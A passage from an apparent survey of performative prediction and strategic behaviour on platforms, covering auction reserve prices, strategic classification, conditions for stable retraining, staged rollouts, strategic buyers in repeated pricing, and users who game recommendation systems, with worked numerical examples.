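Chawla and colleagues therefore recommend auctions without reserve prices, in which an advertiser's chance of being served depends only on the rank of its bid. They prove that such an auction can earn at least 1 − ε of the most that any auction of this type can earn, while the error in estimating the revenue of alternatives grows in proportion to 1/ε. Giving up 1% of revenue instead of 10% makes the bound on the error ten times as large. More bids reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many. The revenue loss relative to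 the best auction of any type is usually small but can be as much as three quarters.

A cheaper option is to keep reserve prices but set them slightly below the estimated optimum. Chawla and colleagues describe a field study at Yahoo! in which Ostrovsky and Schwarz did this. The log still included bids just below the estimated optimum, so the platform could notice if the optimum had moved down.

#### Modelling goals as well as habits

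A response table records habits, which partly reflect the old rules, so a platform can also model the goals behind them, such as the value of a click. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) states that an economic model can be solved again under a new policy if it has learned people's preferences and the available technology separately from the policy in force. A model that has learned only the combined result under the old policy will be biased under a new one.

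Most of the display bidders failed to do what their goals required, so a model needs a realistic speed of adjustment as well as a goal. The gradient-descent learner from the Bing study has both. Under first-price rules, a bidder who still bids its full value makes no profit, and its payoff rises as it lowers its bid, so the learner predicts a gradual fall in bids. Its step size would have to be very small to match a fall of 5%. *ADAGE* (2025) builds the same idea into a general simulation framework, in which agents keep adapting while the simulation also adjusts the rules. Modelling adaptation reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the way agents learn may also change.

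A more modest precaution is to train the model to predict changes in behaviour. *Economic World Model* (2026), which simulates households' responses to government policy, warns that a network can fit past decisions well and still fail to predict how people adjust when conditions change. Its network therefore predicts the change in each household's action instead of the action itself, and the training also penalises errors in the predicted response of whole groups. This would help a platform only if its log contained real changes in conditions.

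### Known costs in place of learned habits

Researchers in strategic classification do without a learned response table. They study a decision maker who publishes a rule for sorting people, such as a minimum credit score for a loan, and people who alter their data to get a better result. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's survey of the field, sets out the standard model, in which each person chooses the alteration with the greatest benefit minus cost. The decision maker knows the benefits and costs, so it can calculate the response to any rule, including one that nobody has used.

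Suppose an app store wants to feature apps with a true quality score above 60. Developers can raise an app's score with fake reviews at 100 dollars per point, and being featured is worth 1,000 dollars to them, so they will buy up to 10 points. If the store sets the threshold at 70, only apps with a true score of about 60 or more will reach it. The store then features the right apps, but the developer of an app with a true score of 61 has to spend 900 dollars on fake reviews.

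When it is known how people respond to a rule, learning one takes about as much data as ordinary classification, where the amount depends on how flexible the family of rules is. Podimata reports that choosing the rule with the lowest training error does badly if one ignores manipulation. Researchers have fixed this by replacing each reported data point with the worst original point that could have produced it, and the corrected method needs close to the minimum possible number of examples. Others have extended the VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility, to cases where people value a good result differently.

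There are similar results for decision makers who learn from one person at a time. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times

(number of alterations open to each person) × ln(number of candidate rules)

With five possible alterations and 1,000 rules, this is about 35 times the constant. If the decision maker knows only a list of possible manipulation patterns, the extra data needed grow roughly with the logarithm of the list's length. Unlike the bound of Li and colleagues, results of this kind do not require a log in which people have already tried every response.

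These guarantees depend on the assumed costs and on people responding as modelled. Podimata describes a result showing that a decision maker who trains its rule on a single guess at the cost of manipulation has no useful guarantee unless the guess is exactly right. The decision maker can instead choose the rule that does best in the worst case over a range of costs. Another surveyed paper found that standard methods are brittle when people do not respond optimally.

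Both problems would be serious in ad auctions, where models that assume best response have predicted bids badly and an advertiser's best bid also depends on its rivals. The approach is better suited to cases like the fake reviews, where manipulation has a market price and each developer's result depends mainly on its own score. Even there, the store would have to keep checking that price, since a new supplier of fake reviews could halve it.

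## Deploying a predictor and retraining it on the response

When a search engine shows advertisers a forecast of next week's average bid, some of them change their bids, so the forecast affects the average it predicts. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for falling accuracy, but the retrained model gives a new forecast, and advertisers react to that one too.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) work out when this cycle ends. They replace the fixed distribution of ordinary learning theory with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model θ, and call this kind of prediction performative. Strategic classification is a special case, but the general theory does not require known costs. Its main assumption is that similar models lead to similar data.

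A model is stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data it induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it induces, and the optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A platform can check that a model is stable using only the data it gets while using that model, but to check that a model is optimal, it has to know what data every other model would have produced.

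### When retraining settles

In the simplest example, the platform publishes a single number θ as its forecast of the agents' average action, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining then sets the next forecast to the average action just observed. The table uses invented numbers to compare four ways agents might respond, starting from a forecast of 0.

| Average action when the forecast is θ | Successive forecasts | Result |
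|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5θ | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| 1 + 1.5θ | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | grows without limit |
| 1 − 0.5θ | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at 0.67 |
| 1 − 1.5θ | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | swings more and more widely |

If the slope is positive, agents move towards the forecast, as advertisers might if they treat it as a recommendation. If it is negative, they move away from it, as drivers do when an app predicts a traffic jam. In both cases, retraining converges if the slope's absolute value is less than 1 and does not converge if it is greater than 1.

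Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest the distribution can move when θ changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The loss has curvature at least γ, and β limits how fast its gradient changes as the model or the data change. Each retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the previous one. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With a slope of 0.5, the distance to the stable forecast halves with each retraining and falls from 2 to below 0.02 after seven.

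Curvature in the loss stops the best model from jumping when the data change a little. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining then alternates between the two ends forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

A platform can add curvature to the loss by penalising large values of θ, but retraining may then converge to an inaccurate forecast. For example, retraining on squared error alone diverges when the average response to a forecast θ is 1 + 1.5θ. If the platform adds a penalty of θ² to the squared error, each retraining sets the forecast to half the observed average, and the forecast converges to 2. The actual average at that forecast is 4.

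### When the response jumps

The condition also fails if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in behaviour. This happens whenever someone uses a cutoff to decide whether to act on the forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and their actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. An ad platform that sends account managers only to advertisers it expects to leave would create a similar jump.

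In an extreme version, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No forecast is stable. Retraining on the latest outcome gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each as wrong as it can be. If the platform instead retrains on all the outcomes so far, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, and the squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest any fixed forecast can achieve here.

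Farina and Perdomo turn this into a general method. The platform retrains on its whole history, keeps every model it has produced and picks one at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however agents respond, provided the loss has enough curvature. After 100 retrainings in the cutoff example, the mixture's expected loss is at most 0.056 above that of the best single forecast for the same data. Finding a single stable model can be as computationally hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game.

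The method also helps with sample size. Under Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee, the number of observations required per round grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a sensitivity of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.1, each additional variable multiplies the requirement by 20. With the mixture, the requirement grows only polynomially, but a platform would have to keep old models in service, including some it knows to be poor.

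### Stable forecasts that are not the best

Return to the response 1 + 0.5θ, and suppose that a higher forecast also makes agents' actions more varied, with a variance of 1 + 0.2θ. The performative risk is the variance plus the squared bias:

risk = (1 + 0.2θ) + (1 + 0.5θ − θ)²

The stable forecast, 2, has no bias and a risk of 1.40. A forecast of 1.6 leads to an average action of 1.8, so it is too low by 0.2. Its squared bias is 0.04, but the variance falls to 1.32, for a risk of 1.36. This is the lowest possible risk, so the optimal forecast is biased. Retraining never finds it, because the unbiased forecast always looks better on the data from any given round.

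Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. They conclude that a stable model is nearly optimal when the response is weak. However, this bound can be as large as the whole range of models, in which case it doesn't show that a stable model is close to an optimal one.

For example, a marketplace decides how heavily to promote a group of sellers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion at level θ costs ½θ² and brings in θ times the sellers' stock, and the sellers adjust their stock to 0.75θ. Full promotion earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. But an analyst who takes the stock of 0.75 as given will calculate that the best level is 0.75. The sellers then cut their stock to 0.56, which makes 0.56 appear to be the best level, and further rounds drive both promotion and stock towards zero. Retraining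 converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the least profitable level. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies this possibility when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

The marketplace could have discovered its mistake only by trying different levels of promotion and comparing the results after sellers had adjusted. The platform's choice of loss also matters, because if it includes only prediction error, the optimal model may make agents more predictable without making them or the platform better off.

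### Gradual responses

So far, agents have responded fully before the platform retrains. Real advertisers take longer, as the slow adjustment to first-price auctions showed. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the next distribution depend on the present one as well as on the model. Under their assumptions, retraining converges if

ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

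For squared error this means a sensitivity below 0.5 instead of below 1. One of their examples shows why the limit has to be stricter. Suppose that

average action = 1 + 0.6 × previous average action + 0.6 × forecast

If the platform raises its forecast by 1, the average rises by 0.6 in the first round. It keeps rising, to a total increase of 1.5, because each round's behaviour carries over into the next. Retraining after every round makes the average grow by a factor of 1.2 each time, but a platform that measured only the first round would think retraining was safe.

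A delay can also stabilise retraining. Suppose that a higher forecast θ lowers the agents' eventual average, which is 1 − 1.5θ, but that agents cover only half the remaining distance to it in each round. Retraining then converges to 0.4, whereas the forecast would oscillate more and more widely if agents reacted fully at once. The platform can get the same effect by moving its forecast only halfway to the new average. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining with a penalty that prevents large jumps between successive models. If the slope is above 1, smaller steps only make the forecast diverge more slowly.

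Brown and colleagues also consider groups that react at different speeds. The fastest group responds to the current model, the second to the model before it, and so on. Large advertisers with agencies, for example, might react faster than small ones who log in once a month. With k groups, the platform can retrain every round or wait k rounds for all of them to catch up.

A simulation of loan applicants compared retraining every round with waiting longer between retrainings. It used real credit records of 18,357 people and an assumed rule for how applicants alter their data. With three groups that responded at different speeds, retraining every round always settled sooner, but waiting needed fewer retrainings unless the response was very strong. In the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest, and waiting barely reduced the difference.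 The model usually became accurate long before it stopped changing, so a platform does not need to wait for complete stability to have a useful model.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the response is not too sensitive.

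### Several platforms at once

Advertisers use more than one search engine, and drivers use more than one ride-hailing app. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies settings where each platform's data depend on the models that all the platforms deploy. In one of its examples, several mapping apps forecast travel times on the same roads, and all the forecasts affect where people drive.

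Suppose two platforms forecast the same average action, which is 1 + 0.6 × (first forecast + second forecast). If the second platform keeps its forecast fixed, the first can retrain safely because its own slope is only 0.6. Each platform would measure this slope in its own experiments. But when both retrain on the same data, their forecasts rise together, so the combined slope is 1.2 and both forecasts grow without bound.

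Narang and colleagues prove that joint retraining converges if the squares of the platforms' εβ/γ ratios sum to less than 1. In this example, this condition requires each platform's slope to be below 0.5. With three similar platforms, the limit would be one third. An outcome is stable if each platform's model is the best one for its current data. A platform may still gain by choosing a different model and thereby changing the data, so a stable outcome need not be an equilibrium in the economists' sense. The mixture method of Farina and Perdomo extends to several platforms and to gradual responses.

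### From a trial group to everyone

Most of this theory lets the platform train on the whole population as it reacts, or on a fresh sample from it in each round. But a platform usually tries a new tool on a limited group first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what such a trial can guarantee. The platform draws n agents once, fits a model, shows them its predictions and retrains on their changed data, possibly several times. It then releases the model to everyone, and the rest of the population reacts too.

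Their bounds on the resulting error contain a sampling term, which shrinks as the trial group grows, and a reaction term of the form

constant × √(m/n) × (1 + r + r² + …)

where m is the largest number of trial agents who change in any round. The sum has one term for each round in which the group reacts. The growth factor r is ε(1 + β/γ), the same quantity that Brown and colleagues require to be below 1. If r is 0.5, the sum never exceeds 2, however often the platform retrains. If r is 2, it reaches 31 after five rounds.

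A larger trial reduces the reaction term only if a smaller share of the group reacts. If 1% of agents change, √(m/n) is 0.1, and if 25% change, it is 0.5. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Their guarantee weakens when more agents react, but the error itself does not necessarily grow. For example, if every advertiser accepted the platform's suggested bid, the platform could predict bids perfectly. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives a bound for a narrower class of problems, with two possible outcomes and a simple form of response. In one of its examples, the flexibility of the model family matters less than it would if nobody reacted.

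#### The worst case

The bounds of Rodemann and colleagues are pessimistic because they allow the trial group and the population to react in opposite ways. In the worst case, the trial group fulfils the predictions while everyone else defies them. Suppose the trial group's average action is 1 + 0.5θ, as before, but the rest of the population's is 1 − 0.5θ. After a few retrainings, the platform forecasts 2, which matches the trial group's average. When the platform releases this forecast to everyone else, their average is 0.

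The initial model would have done better. It forecasts 1, based on data collected before anyone had seen a prediction. The wider population responds with an average of 0.5, so the model's squared bias is 0.25, compared with 4 for the retrained model. Consistent with this, Rodemann and colleagues prove that the initial model has the tightest guarantee of all the models in the sequence.

If the population reacts as the trial group did, retraining helps. The initial forecast of 1 then leads to an average of 1.5 and the same squared bias of 0.25. After one retraining, the forecast of 1.5 leads to an average of 1.75 and a squared bias of 0.06. Whether to keep the initial model or retrain it therefore depends on how closely we assume the population resembles the trial group.

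According to Rodemann and colleagues, later rounds are useful in either case because they provide more data on how many agents react. Suppose 120 of 1,000 trial agents change in the first round, and 60, 40, 45 and 35 in the next four. Using only the round with the most changes gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 13.7% for the share of the population that will react. Pooling all five rounds lowers the limit to 6.6%.

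The pooled figure looks too optimistic. Pooling means counting five observations of the same 1,000 agents as 5,000 independent ones, and assuming that the share who react stays the same. The rest of the population will be seeing predictions for the first time, so the trial's first round is probably the better guide. Both figures also depend on the trial group being a random sample, which a group of volunteers or a single city would not be.

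#### The German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Employment offices in several countries predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people training, and the training may make the prediction wrong. The sample consists of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The researchers report that, with 95% probability, the expected error of a model refitted on the changed data exceeds its training error by at most 0.3.

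The error here is the logistic loss, which is 0.69 for a forecast of 50% for everyone. A margin of 0.3 is therefore large, but it would still be informative. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration, because the records do not include any predictions that people could have reacted to. The 1,816 people are all those whose records changed, for whatever reason.

The figure of 0.3 is the sum of a sampling term of 0.01 and a reaction term of 0.29, and neither matches the theorem. The sampling term should shrink like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of dimensions in the data. The rate slows with every added dimension because the proof compares the whole distribution of the sample with that of the population. The researchers compress 28 characteristics into four and give ν as 4, but their calculation uses the exponent −½ instead of −¼. With −¼, the sampling term is 0.20. By the paper's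 definition, ν should also count the outcome, which makes ν 5 and the sampling term 0.32.

| Exponent | Sampling term for 60,147 people | Data needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, as in the calculation | 0.02 | 4 times as much |
| 1/4, for four characteristics | 0.20 | 16 times as much |
| 1/5, counting the outcome as well | 0.32 | 32 times as much |

With all 28 characteristics, halving the term would take more than 200 million times as much data. For a simple family such as logistic regression, a more specialised proof might restore a rate close to the square root.

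The reaction term is also too small. If 3% of people change and each may move across the whole range of the data, which is √5 wide, the distribution moves by up to √0.03 × √5 = 0.39. The theorem multiplies this by the loss's sensitivity to the data, which the researchers set at 2.24, to get 0.87. The corrected total is at least 1.07, which is more than the loss of an uninformative forecast, so the guarantee has no practical value here.

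A second illustration simulates giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers and assumes that everyone trained finds work. The bound rises with the share trained, but by the paper's formula the reaction term is 5.6 even at 1%, about eight times the loss of the uninformative forecast. The bounds help identify what can go wrong in a trial, but a platform cannot use them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

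### Measured effects on real platforms

Researchers have rarely measured directly how agents respond to a platform's predictor. Perdomo and colleagues, and later Brown and colleagues, used real credit data but simulated the applicants' reactions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that large platforms routinely run experiments on engagement and advertising but seldom let outside researchers use them. The main exception it cites is Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, which tested changes to users' feeds.

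*Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of how users respond to ad positions in search results. The study found that moving an ad from the second position to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second position's average of 0.0233. If a search engine puts an ad first because it predicts that the ad will be popular, the ad gets more clicks and the prediction looks better than it was. These clicks also appear in the advertiser's report, so the predictor affects the advertiser's next bid, but the study did not measure that effect.

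The figure is a lower bound on the search engine's performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer the people who use it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that the definition applies to both sides of a market. A platform could therefore measure its power over advertisers by changing its predictor for a random sample of them and recording how much their bids change.

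### A staged rollout

The theory depends on a response that nobody has measured in advance, so the platform has to measure it during the release. Suppose a search engine has a bid-forecasting tool that has passed its hold-out tests, and the search engine can divide its advertisers into 200 markets that barely affect one another. It should randomise whole markets, as Google does in its pricing experiments.

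The search engine first draws 20 markets at random as a comparison group that never gets the tool, then another 20 for the trial. If bids rise in both groups, the cause is probably a holiday or a change in demand, but if they rise only in the trial markets, it is probably the tool. There are also statistical methods for this problem, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions in streams of data. A comparison group is simpler, though, and relies on fewer assumptions.

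Estimating the slope of the response requires different forecasts in different trial markets. The engine can randomly assign each of two candidate models to ten markets. Suppose their forecasts differ by 1 unit and average bids vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope then has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1. If the forecasts differ by only 0.2, the standard error rises to about 0.45, which is too large to distinguish them reliably.

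The engine should leave both models unchanged until the difference between the trial and comparison markets stops growing. Retraining earlier would mix the response to the old model with the response to the new one, and the slope from the first week may be far below the eventual slope. The engine can then retrain and extend the tool to 40 new markets, using the initial model in half and the retrained model in the other half. This tests directly whether the new markets react as the trial markets did, and the choice between retraining and keeping the initial model depends on the answer.

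The platform should repeat the comparison each time it extends the tool to more advertisers, because the response may change as more of them use it. A traffic app that redirects a few drivers saves them time, but if it redirects everyone, the traffic jam moves to the new route. The procedure also assumes that advertisers react to the forecasts they see, not to knowing that their reactions will train the next model.

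Some signs of trouble appear in ordinary monitoring data, while others require the comparison group.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each retraining changes the forecast by more than the last, in the same direction | Agents follow the forecast too closely, or another platform is retraining on the same agents | Stop retraining and cap the forecast |
| Forecasts alternate between too high and too low | Agents react against the forecast | Move only part of the way to each new estimate |
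| The difference from the comparison group is still growing | Some agents have not finished adjusting | Wait before retraining or extending the tool |
| Errors are low in the trial markets but high in new ones | The trial group was unusual | Return to the initial model and collect data in the new markets |
| Errors are low everywhere, but advertisers do worse than in the comparison group | The model is stable but has settled at a poor outcome | Test models with clearly different forecasts |

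The last of these is the easiest to miss, because every measure of predictive accuracy will look good. In the marketplace example, the forecasts of sellers' stock became steadily more accurate as the business disappeared. At every stage, the platform therefore has to compare revenue and advertisers' results with those in the comparison markets. It should decide before the release how large a loss would make it withdraw the tool.

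## Agents who anticipate the learning or act through software

An agent that knows its actions will train the platform's next model may act against its immediate interest to influence that model. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay up to 10 dollars for an item. A seller who is still learning what the buyer will pay asks for 6, and the buyer knows the seller will ask for 3 in the next round if the buyer refuses. Buying now brings a profit of 4 dollars, and waiting brings 7. If the buyer wants only one item and values a dollar of profit in the next round at δ dollars today, waiting is better when 7δ > 4, which means δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

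A buyer that wants an item in every round has to give up the first one to lower the price. Suppose the price stays at 6 if the buyer accepts it, but drops to 3 once the buyer has refused 6. Refusing costs the buyer 4 dollars now and saves 3 in each later round. With only one later round, the buyer never gains by refusing. With two, the buyer gains when δ is above 0.76, and if the rounds go on indefinitely, the threshold is 4/7 again. Advertisers may take part in the same auctions for months, so a small saving per round can justify an early loss.

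A model that assumes the buyer accepts every price below its value would infer from these two decisions that the buyer values the item at between 3 and 6 dollars. The regret-based estimates described earlier would give the same range, because they take the recorded prices as given and ignore that the refusal lowered the price. The model may keep predicting the buyer's decisions correctly as long as the seller adjusts its prices in the same way. If the seller instead committed permanently to a price of 8 dollars, the model would predict no sales, but the buyer would accept every time.

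### Learning prices from patient buyers

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study this problem for ad exchanges, where many auctions have only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's revenue depends entirely on the reserve price. The seller announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer chooses the strategy that maximises its total discounted profit.

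The seller's ordinary regret is a useless measure of a pricing algorithm when the buyer is strategic. If the buyer refuses every price above one cent, the best fixed price in hindsight is one cent, so an algorithm that learns to charge one cent has almost no regret. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the revenue that the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, minus the revenue the seller actually earns.

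Their results depend on the buyer's horizon, the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the horizon in a long series is about 1/(1 − γ), so it is 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. Their simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price, lowers the price by a small percentage after every refusal and never raises it. For a buyer with a fixed value v, the strategic regret over T rounds is at most about

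4 × v × horizon × √T

Over a million rounds, this is 4% of the revenue from an honest buyer if the horizon is 10 rounds and 40% if it is 100.

If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can alternate between testing every price on a list and charging the price that did best in the test. The buyer has a reason to lie only during the tests, because its decisions at other times do not affect later prices. Lying costs the buyer more when tests are longer, since it must turn down a larger number of profitable purchases. A seller should therefore test for longer with a strategic buyer than with an honest one.

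Amin and colleagues also prove that every pricing algorithm has strategic regret at least proportional to the buyer's horizon. If the buyer does not discount the future, its horizon is as long as the seller's, and the seller loses a share of its revenue that does not shrink with more data.

They argue that advertisers are less patient than sellers, for example because an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release. But the horizon is measured in auctions rather than days, so a buyer that enters 5,000 auctions a day and values tomorrow's profit half as much as today's still has a horizon of about 7,200 rounds. For such a buyer, the bound for the simple algorithm exceeds the seller's total revenue over a year.

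### Delaying the update

A platform can make lying less attractive by learning more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a platform that ignores each action for D rounds. A lie then affects only what happens after the delay. If the most an agent can earn in a round is 1, everything after the delay is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to it today, so it will not give up more than that to mislead the platform. To keep this amount below ε, the platform needs a delay of

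D = horizon × ln(horizon ÷ ε)

For ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 rounds if γ is 0.99. In the opening example, if the buyer can earn at most 10 dollars in a round, it would then give up at most 10 cents, so it would refuse a price of 6 dollars only if the item were worth less than 6.10 dollars to it.

The buyer can still tell small lies, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate slightly wrong answers. For a buyer with a fixed value, Haghtalab and colleagues use a form of binary search. The seller tests a price once, charges a price it already knows to be safe until the delay is over, and then narrows the range of possible values, leaving a margin for a small lie. With a horizon of 100, a million rounds and a buyer whose value is half the maximum price, the seller is guaranteed to lose less than 2% of the revenue it would get from an honest buyer, compared with 40% for the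 simple algorithm of Amin and colleagues. The seller must know how patient the buyer is. If it does not, it can run several copies of the search with longer and longer delays and combine their results, though this weakens the guarantee somewhat.

For real advertisers, the required delay could be impractically long. Suppose an advertiser changes its bid once a day and values profit a month from now half as much as profit today, which gives it a horizon of about 44 days. To keep it from sacrificing more than 1% of its maximum daily profit, the formula requires a delay of about a year. A shorter delay may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case, in which one day's lie changes every later day as much as possible. But a platform that waits months to use new data also reacts late to real changes in demand.

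### Users who train their recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, doubt that delays would solve the problem. They think people consider how a platform will use their behaviour but give little thought to when, so they model people as caring only about the long run.

In the model, the platform repeatedly makes a proposal, such as a film or a ride, and a person responds. The platform has a finite list of types of people and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule after every response. An algorithm turns these probabilities into new proposals. A naive person always gives the response with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic person works out which probabilities the platform will eventually assign for each way of behaving, then chooses the behaviour with the best long-run payoff after subtracting the effort of departing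 from their natural behaviour.

One of the paper's examples is a film service, here with invented numbers. The service has 50 horror films and 50 comedies, and it classes each viewer as a type who clicks only on horror, only on comedies or on both. Apart from a few random recommendations, it shows viewers only films that fit their type. Suppose a viewer likes 40 of the horror films and 30 of the comedies. If they click on every film they like, the service recommends all the films equally, and they like 70% of what they see. If they click only on the horror films they like, the service shows them only horror, and they like 80%.

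The service earns money from clicks, so it gains too, but in the pricing example the buyer gains what the seller loses. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never hurts the platform if the platform and the person have identical payoffs, and that the same holds for some partly aligned payoffs. Both results assume that the platform's algorithm stays the same.

Now suppose the service stops recommending 50 films that it considers toxic: 35 horror films that the viewer likes and 15 comedies that the viewer dislikes. The viewer likes 5 of the 15 remaining horror films and 30 of the 35 remaining comedies. The log contains no clicks on comedies, so the service predicts that the viewer will click on only a third of its recommendations. But the viewer now does better by ignoring horror. Once the service relearns the viewer's type, it recommends comedies, and the viewer clicks on 86% of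 them.

| Viewer | Share clicked before the change | Share predicted from the log | Actual share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Strategic | 80% | 33% | 86% |

A service that relied on its log would reject a change that would have increased clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a prediction from the log can be almost as wrong as possible, even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the list of types can describe almost any behaviour. This worst-case theorem shows that the prediction fails for some possible preferences, which may be unusual. If people are naive, a detailed enough list makes the prediction as accurate as the platform wants.

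A longer list of types can also backfire. The viewer benefits because the service misclassifies them as a horror fan. If the service adds a type that fits their clicks better but leads to worse recommendations, the viewer has to change their behaviour again and may end up clicking less.

Some platforms respond by switching to a signal that people are not yet manipulating, such as time spent on each post. Cen and colleagues expect this to work only until people find out. They recommend reducing the benefit of strategic behaviour instead, for example by letting people choose between several algorithms. With separate feeds for horror and comedy, a viewer could click on everything they liked without spoiling either feed.

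#### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, who listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a purpose-built player that chose every song at random. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's musical taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

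Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. A behaviour model trained on one group would have predicted the other's behaviour very poorly, although both groups used the same player and song collection. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

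One objection is that participants simply did what the instructions hinted at. The researchers reply, fairly convincingly, that people who were told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than those given no information, although their instructions did not mention ratings. It is harder to explain why the information about the algorithm had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If people were rating songs to influence their recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive them. The researchers call this surprising and suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on likes out of habit. The promise of recommendations may also have just made people more engaged.

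In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on platforms they use in daily life. Some said they gave a "like" to songs they hated so they would hear more of the genre, and others browsed privately to keep a search out of their profile. The figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

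The experiment is better evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour than that people plan far ahead. Advertisers and workers usually have to guess how a platform's algorithm works, which may weaken the effect, but they also have more to gain. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry cite reports that Uber drivers changed which rides they accept and cancel after the company altered its algorithm.

### Anticipating other agents, or joining them

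A single agent can rarely change a model trained on thousands of others, but it can try to predict how the others will change it. A job applicant might avoid a popular keyword because they expect screening software to stop rewarding it once everyone uses it. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) study what happens when a platform keeps retraining on data from people who reason this way.

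Level-k thinking, an idea from behavioural economics, can be used to model agents who anticipate the learning. A level-1 agent responds to the current model. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out what model the platform would train on their data and responds to that model. Agents at each higher level look one more step ahead.

In the earlier example, the platform publishes a forecast θ and level-1 agents respond with an average action of 1 + 0.5θ. Level-2 agents expect the next forecast to be 1 + 0.5θ, so their average action is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5θ) = 1.5 + 0.25θ.

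| Agents | Average action when the forecast is θ | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 1 | 1 + 0.5θ | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 |
| Half at each level | 1.25 + 0.375θ | 0, 1.25, 1.719, 1.895, 1.960 |
| All at level 2 | 1.5 + 0.25θ | 0, 1.5, 1.875, 1.969, 1.992 |

All three series approach 2, but the level-2 agents get there twice as fast. Zhu and colleagues prove this in general, under the same condition that guarantees convergence for ordinary retraining. Because the final model is the same, agents who look further ahead are no better off in the long run. If the condition fails, looking ahead can make the forecasts grow even faster. For example, a level-1 response of 1 + 1.5θ has a slope of 1.5, which rises to 2.25 at level 2.

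#### Coordinated action

Agents who act together can change what the model predicts. Suppose a delivery platform uses couriers' reports to predict how long each job takes, and pays according to the prediction. A job takes 30 minutes, but the couriers want the platform to predict 40. If only one courier reports 40, the model hardly changes, but if all of them do, the next model predicts 40. This works because the platform tries to be accurate by matching the reports. The example assumes that couriers lose nothing by reporting falsely and that the platform has no other way to time the job.

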